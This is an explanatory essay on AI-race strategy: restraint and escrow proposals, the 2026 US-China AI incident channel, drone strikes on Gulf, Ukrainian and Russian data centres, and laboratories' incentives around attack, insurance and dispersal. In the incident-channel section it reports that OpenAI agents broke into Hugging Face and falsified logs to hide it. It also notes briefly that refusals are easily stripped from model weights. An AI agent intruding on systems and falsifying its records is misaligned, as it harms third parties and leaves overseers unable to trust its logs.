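With an escrow, the United States would leave something valuable with a third party and lose it if it trampled anyone. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. Its promise not to trample others would be believable because the host could seize the chips, which Aschenbrenner saw as a danger of building abroad. The host would have to act before the United States took the chips back by force, and the deposit might have to grow with the American economy.

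Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their owner might fake an attack in order to fire them, or an enemy might prevent them from detecting a real one. A simpler design would disable a missile when it entered a particular country's airspace. But that missile could not retaliate against the country either, so the design would be poorly suited to a nuclear deterrent.

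Patell and Guest also describe automatic degradation, in which a system would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. An enemy could try to trigger the system with false evidence. Patell and Guest note that China may already have a manual version, because the hacking group Volt Typhoon, which American agencies link to the Chinese state, has kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

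Foreclosure guarantees built into AI systems would be hard to verify. A rival would need to know that the systems it could inspect were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its refusals. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that helped people design them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

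### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

The game above assumes that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. A real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against others. Patell and Guest think these doubts make restraint much more practical, because the United States has to remove only part of the rival's fear.

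In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it holds back only if it puts the chance of abuse at 20% or less. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will get it. The chance of an American advantage is then 36%, and the rival can hold back even if it thinks there is a 55% chance that the United States would abuse it. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until then.

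This help could disappear quickly during a visible intelligence explosion. The 36% might rise towards 100%, and a rival that still saw a 55% chance of American aggression would then have reason to attack. Measures that are enough during a period of doubt may therefore fail when the United States most needs them. Restraint also does not address the fear that the AI itself will escape control, an outcome IAPS considers no better for China than American domination.

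### Other proposals for restraint

Patell and Guest mention three other pieces from 2026 that discuss restraint or related ideas. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, so his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, adds intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI and protection against attack. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

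Mazarr's plan to hide and disperse American AI systems partly conflicts with foreclosure guarantees, because China would then find it harder to confirm that the United States had no secret AI.

Frelinger and Mueller put more weight on making the United States resilient than on reassuring its rivals. Their strategy might still make war less likely, since a country that expects to survive its rival's progress has less reason to attack. But they want to keep as many long-term options open as possible, whereas a foreclosure guarantee deliberately gives up an option.

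In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in an older sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to trade and domestic investment. In their view, China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, and a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security. A government that accepted this would have less reason to attack Chinese projects, but China would still not know how the United States would behave with a decisive advantage.

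### Can states trust a rival, and should they reassure it?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can trust a rival that has superintelligence. They say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use it only peacefully. They would rather rely on MAIM. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately.

Their own model supports Hendrycks and Khoja if the advantage is certain and very valuable, because the penalty for breaking a promise would then have to be enormous. The case for distrust is weaker while rivals are unsure of the advantage. A state might also use both approaches in turn, accepting reassurance in the early stages and insisting on the power to stop its rival later.

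Some Americans may object that their country should not make any concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that restraint benefits the United States, since a preventive war with a nearly equal power would do it extreme harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

This is a good reply if an attack is reasonably likely. If the danger is as low as Burdette and Demelash think, it more easily justifies talks and better oversight than leaving valuable chips abroad. Patell and Guest also recognise that adversaries might use the threat of war to demand commitments that go well beyond respect for their sovereignty.

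### The US-China channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's title doesn't mean that the talks cover only AI far beyond human ability.

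The announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what the governments would tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

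聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. It came out before the meeting, so it doesn't establish whether the talks took place or what they covered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had said he expected the dialogue to include methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

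Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement might prevent an AI from starting a war by itself, but it would not stop a president from ordering a first strike.

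A channel can help when one government misunderstands an incident. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might suspect sabotage, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered sabotage would also call it an accident, so the United States would need to provide evidence that China could check. The agent's records might not be enough. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

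The commitment problem remains even if both governments tell the truth, because a channel does not reduce what a state could gain from a decisive advantage or increase the penalty for breaking a promise. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists the topics Bessent has mentioned as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. These topics don't include how either country would use a decisive advantage.

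Patell and Guest would still value the talks as a place to negotiate stronger commitments. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, is less hopeful and thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows.

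## 2025 to 2026: what the risk of attack does to a laboratory's incentives

The American government could promise restraint, but the companies that run the laboratories decide how fast to train new models and where to build data centres, mainly for commercial reasons. In a foreign attack, a company could lose expensive property and perhaps the race, but if the attack led to war, other people would suffer almost all of the harm.

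### A company's calculation

In most race models of the 2010s, rivals could not damage a company's project. In an illustrative case that includes the risk of attack, speeding up adds 10 percentage points to a company's chance of winning a $500 billion prize, an expected gain of $50 billion. It also adds 2 points to the chance that a foreign state destroys the company's $40 billion campus, an expected loss of $0.8 billion. The company speeds up because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

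If the attack would start a war costing $10 trillion, the same 2 points also mean an expected public loss of $200 billion. If only one attack in four led to war, the expected public loss would still be $50 billion, about as much as the company gains. Part of the company's gain is also not a gain to the public, because another company might have won the prize instead.

This may understate what the company risks, since an attack could also end its chance of winning. Suppose that chance is 30% at the slower pace, which provokes no attack, and 40% at the faster one. An attack would then cost the company $240 billion on average, because it would lose the $40 billion campus and a 40% chance of $500 billion. The table compares several possible losses with the average gain of $50 billion from going faster.

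| What an attack costs | Expected loss from 2 points of extra risk | Extra risk at which going faster stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| The campus | $0.8 billion | Never |
| The campus and the chance of the prize | $4.8 billion | About 21 points |
| A whole company worth $1 trillion | $20 billion | 5 points |
| The public's loss in a $10 trillion war | $200 billion | 0.5 points |

The third row shows what would happen if a law made the company pay for the war. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so even the strictest liability law would leave this company willing to take ten times as much risk as the public should accept.

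The threat might even make a company go faster. If the risk of attack is 1% a month, a 24-month project has a 21% chance of being attacked, and a 12-month project has an 11% chance. Going faster stops reducing the company's overall risk only if it alarms the foreign state enough to double the monthly risk.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. Several Emirati banks and a ride-hailing service had outages.

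Two days later AWS said recovery in the Emirates was progressing. In April it lost a second group of data centres in Bahrain, which took its whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September the company said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups.

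Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. Iran has also threatened other technology companies. An Iranian news agency linked to the Guard published a list of 29 offices, data centres and research centres belonging to seven American companies, including Nvidia, according to Thanh Niên's *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI*. At the end of March the Guard called the Middle Eastern facilities of 18 American companies legitimate targets.

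Data centres became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine that autumn. Between 23 September and 8 October, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight companies in Ukraine, as Meduza reported in *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The Russian Defence Ministry claimed the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces.

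Ukraine then struck back at Russia's AI companies. Its drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, on 8, 9 and 11 October. On 14 October they hit the state bank Sberbank's unfinished data centre at Balakovo, and on 18 October they hit a data centre that served the social network VKontakte. Experts thought full repairs could take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

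The Balakovo strike looks most like an attack on an unfinished AI project. Sberbank and Yandex are the main Russian AI developers, and the site was due to house Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027. But Veja's *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia* reports Sberbank's own estimate that Russian companies are up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, so Ukraine had no Russian breakthrough to prevent. The headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) nevertheless presents AI as the motive. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the second Yandex strike a "tit-for-tat response".

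No attacker in either war said it feared a rival's lead in AI. The attackers cited military use or retaliation, and they were already at war. The attacks are therefore good evidence of how easily drones can disable a data centre, but weak evidence of whether a state would start a conflict to do so.

Ukraine bombed AI facilities inside a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response. Russia continued its drone attacks on Ukrainian data centres, including one in Dnipro on 2 December, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. But Russia had already been at war for more than four years, so another kind of target probably did little to change its view of the conflict. A missile strike on a Chinese or American data centre in peacetime would be a much larger escalation.

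### Publicity

A company that seems close to a breakthrough finds it easier to attract investors, customers and staff, so it has a reason to announce progress early and perhaps to exaggerate it. A foreign government that believes these announcements may conclude that it has little time left to act. The United States similarly overestimated the Soviet missile force after Khrushchev's boasts.

A company gets most of the benefit from claiming to be far ahead, while the public bears most of the harm if the claim sets off a false alarm. Keeping quiet would not fully solve the problem, because a government that learns nothing may suspect the worst. The safest announcements would probably be accurate ones that outsiders could check, but a company has little commercial reason to publish evidence that it is further behind than people think.

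Companies also reveal where their computers are. Yandex said in 2021 that its data centre in the town of Sasovo held two of its three supercomputers, and its employees showed off the site's equipment in September 2026. Drones struck the site the next month. Meduza considered it unclear whether Ukraine was aiming at the data centre or at the machine-tool plant next to it, so the publicity may have made no difference.

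### One site or several

Training a model in one place, where the chips can exchange data quickly, is simpler and cheaper. Spreading the chips across several sites makes it harder to destroy them all, but only if the attacker can't reach every site.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. This protects well against accidents. If each of three zones has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that two or more fail that year is about 0.03%. But an enemy can attack several zones, and Iran disabled two of the three Emirati zones on the same day.

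Yandex's experience suggests that dispersal protects ordinary services better than it protects AI training. The company restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other data centres, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*. Its three supercomputers for training AI were at only two sites, Sasovo and Vladimir, and drones hit both sites within four days. Yandex did not say after the first strikes whether the machines had survived. Western sanctions would make any lost chips hard to replace.

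Moving work also requires spare capacity. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) quotes an analyst's warning that Yandex could shift work to its remaining sites only if the attacks stopped. By November almost 90% of Russia's cloud capacity was in use, according to industry estimates in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. A laboratory that already uses every chip it can buy would have the same difficulty. It could keep some chips in reserve in case of attack, but that would put it at a disadvantage in a race against competitors that use all of theirs.

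The Emirates are reconsidering how much computing power to put in one place. G42, an Emirati AI company, is leading construction of a campus near Abu Dhabi that would need five gigawatts of electricity and cover 26 square kilometres. The government may replace part of it with a network of data centres across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), which cites Reuters. The change would not affect the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which is already under construction.

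### Which country?

The Gulf states offer companies competitively priced electricity, modern buildings and access to advanced chips. Operating there also exposes American companies to attack by states that could hardly reach the United States. Iran responded to an American attack by striking Amazon's property in two countries that hosted American bases.

By Bostrom's reasoning, a large American training centre in the Gulf might be a more tempting target than one in Texas, because the host country has a weaker deterrent. The attack would still hit an American company, but a rival could hope that the United States would not go to war over a building in another country. Building abroad could therefore raise the risk of a strike while making it less likely that a strike would lead to war.

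A company weighs the risk of attack differently from a government. If building abroad saves the company $5 billion and adds 3 percentage points to the chance of losing a $40 billion campus, the expected loss rises by only $1.2 billion, so the company builds abroad. Its government might also count the lost chips as a national setback and might have to decide whether to retaliate.

Within a country, following Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build far from cities would mostly protect people who have no say in where a company builds. When Ukrainian drones attacked Balakovo, they also damaged several residential buildings, and one person in the city died, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). A company has little incentive to spare its neighbours this risk unless planning rules or lawsuits force it to.

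### Security spending

Commercial data centres have guards, fences, cameras and alarms. These keep out intruders but don't protect against missiles, as the Associated Press noted in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), carried by WTOP News. An attacker can close a site without hitting the servers by damaging its power or cooling equipment.

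According to EnterpriseAM, possible defences for data centres include nets and devices that jam a drone's navigation, which are fairly cheap, and interceptor missiles and underground buildings, which are expensive. Operators can also store spare parts to shorten repairs. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that companies can harden a data centre in many ways but that the expense makes building in the Gulf look less profitable.

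Suppose a $4 billion defence would cut the chance of attack from 5% to 2.5%. If an attack would destroy only the company's $40 billion campus, the defence would save $1 billion on average, and the company wouldn't buy it. If an attack would also end the company's 40% chance of a $500 billion prize, the average saving would rise to $6 billion, and the defence would be worth buying. A company might therefore fortify the site that trains its next model while leaving those that serve customers exposed. A rival could then infer which site mattered most, and Hendrycks and colleagues would add that fortification might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

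Defence against cyber sabotage has a similar gap between private and public benefit. Laboratories have a strong commercial reason to prevent theft, since a competitor with a stolen model could take their customers. They have less commercial reason to prevent sabotage if they can restore their work from backups, even if the same incident could push two governments towards war.

### Insurance and war exclusions

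Insurance can discourage risky behaviour by charging more for it. After the first Iranian strikes, the price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism in the Gulf rose from $250,000 to $5 million a year, according to the chief executive of risk capital at Aon, a large insurance broker (Hoffman 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). The most cover that a developer could buy for one data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million.

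For the $40 billion campus in the example, $100 million would cover a quarter of one percent of the loss, leaving the owner to bear almost all the risk. Even if insurers had offered full cover at the new rate of 5% a year, the $2 billion premium would have been small compared with the $50 billion the company expected to gain by going faster. A perfectly accurate premium would also reflect only the company's own losses, not the $200 billion the public stands to lose from war.

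Ordinary property policies usually exclude damage from war, but the limits of the exclusion are unclear. The American law firm Bracewell (2026) thinks owners may be able to challenge it if their building is in a Gulf country that is not itself at war.

Cyber sabotage is harder still to classify. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a war exclusion did not cover the drug company Merck's losses from malware that insurers blamed on the Russian military. The malware had spread through commercial accounting software to companies uninvolved in any fighting. Covington's *Insurance Coverage Strategies for Losses Arising from the Middle East Conflict* (2026) calls this the leading case, but Covington was the law firm that won it. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) says insurers may now try to exclude cyberattacks by groups that allegedly work for a state, even without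 proof of the connection.

If an insurance payout depended on who had attacked, a laboratory would have a reason to treat sabotage as ordinary crime, while its insurer would have a reason to blame a foreign government. Neither would have much reason to consider how misidentifying the attacker might affect relations between the two countries. If ordinary policies did cover sabotage, companies would have less to lose from it, and so less reason to guard against it, unless insurers demanded better security.

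### Relying on a government

A company can put up protective nets, but it depends on governments to run a national air-defence system and to threaten retaliation. A company that expects governments to protect or compensate it has less reason to avoid alarming a foreign state.

A government may attach conditions to its protection. After the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry began talks with the military about defending data centres, and some members of parliament wanted to move equipment underground. President Putin also ordered privately run data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for possible government use and to make it available within 24 hours of a request. An American laboratory that asked for military protection might likewise have to give the government more say in its work, and would then look less independent to China.

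The laboratory's own government is best placed to make it slow down, because the government can restrict what the laboratory builds and its citizens would suffer in a war. In the example, going faster is worth $50 billion to the laboratory. If a quarter of the harm from the war fell on the laboratory's own country, the country's expected loss would also be $50 billion, and a larger share would justify making the laboratory wait.

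But the government may also want its own country to win. If it valued a national victory at $3 trillion, and the company's extra speed made that victory 10 percentage points more likely, the speed would be worth $300 billion to the government. It would then encourage the company to go faster, despite an expected loss from war of up to $200 billion.

American policy has so far favoured building in the Gulf. In July 2026, four months after the first strikes on AWS, the Trump administration allowed G42 and American companies operating in the Emirates to obtain advanced AI chips without export licences.

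### Has fear of attack slowed anyone down?

Investors could slow a laboratory even if its managers wanted to continue. Yandex's shares fell by more than 4% on the day of the second strike. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new investment there. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has more to fear than these developers, because a war between great powers would damage nearly everything it owns. Such a fund might want a laboratory to slow down, but it seldom has the control to make that happen.

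Investment has mostly continued. Gok and other analysts said in October that more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf was continuing without broad stoppages, and attributed some delays to supply shortages. G42's data-centre division still expected Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts to be ready by the end of the year. Microsoft said in September that it would invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, though only $2 billion of this was new.

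OpenAI's position is less clear. It had agreed to be the Abu Dhabi campus's first tenant but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The newspaper reported no reason from them for the delay, and OpenAI did not respond to it. Even if fear of drones explains the delay, a laboratory that declines to rent computers in Abu Dhabi can rent them elsewhere.

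Some Russian companies are similarly looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. The strikes may well have delayed Yandex's AI work, but any delay would have come from the damage rather than from a decision to be careful.

No frontier laboratory has publicly said that it trains models more slowly because it fears a foreign attack. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to discuss their Gulf plans with EnterpriseAM or did not reply. A company that had slowed down for this reason might not admit it, because that would worry its investors and show the foreign government that the threat had worked.
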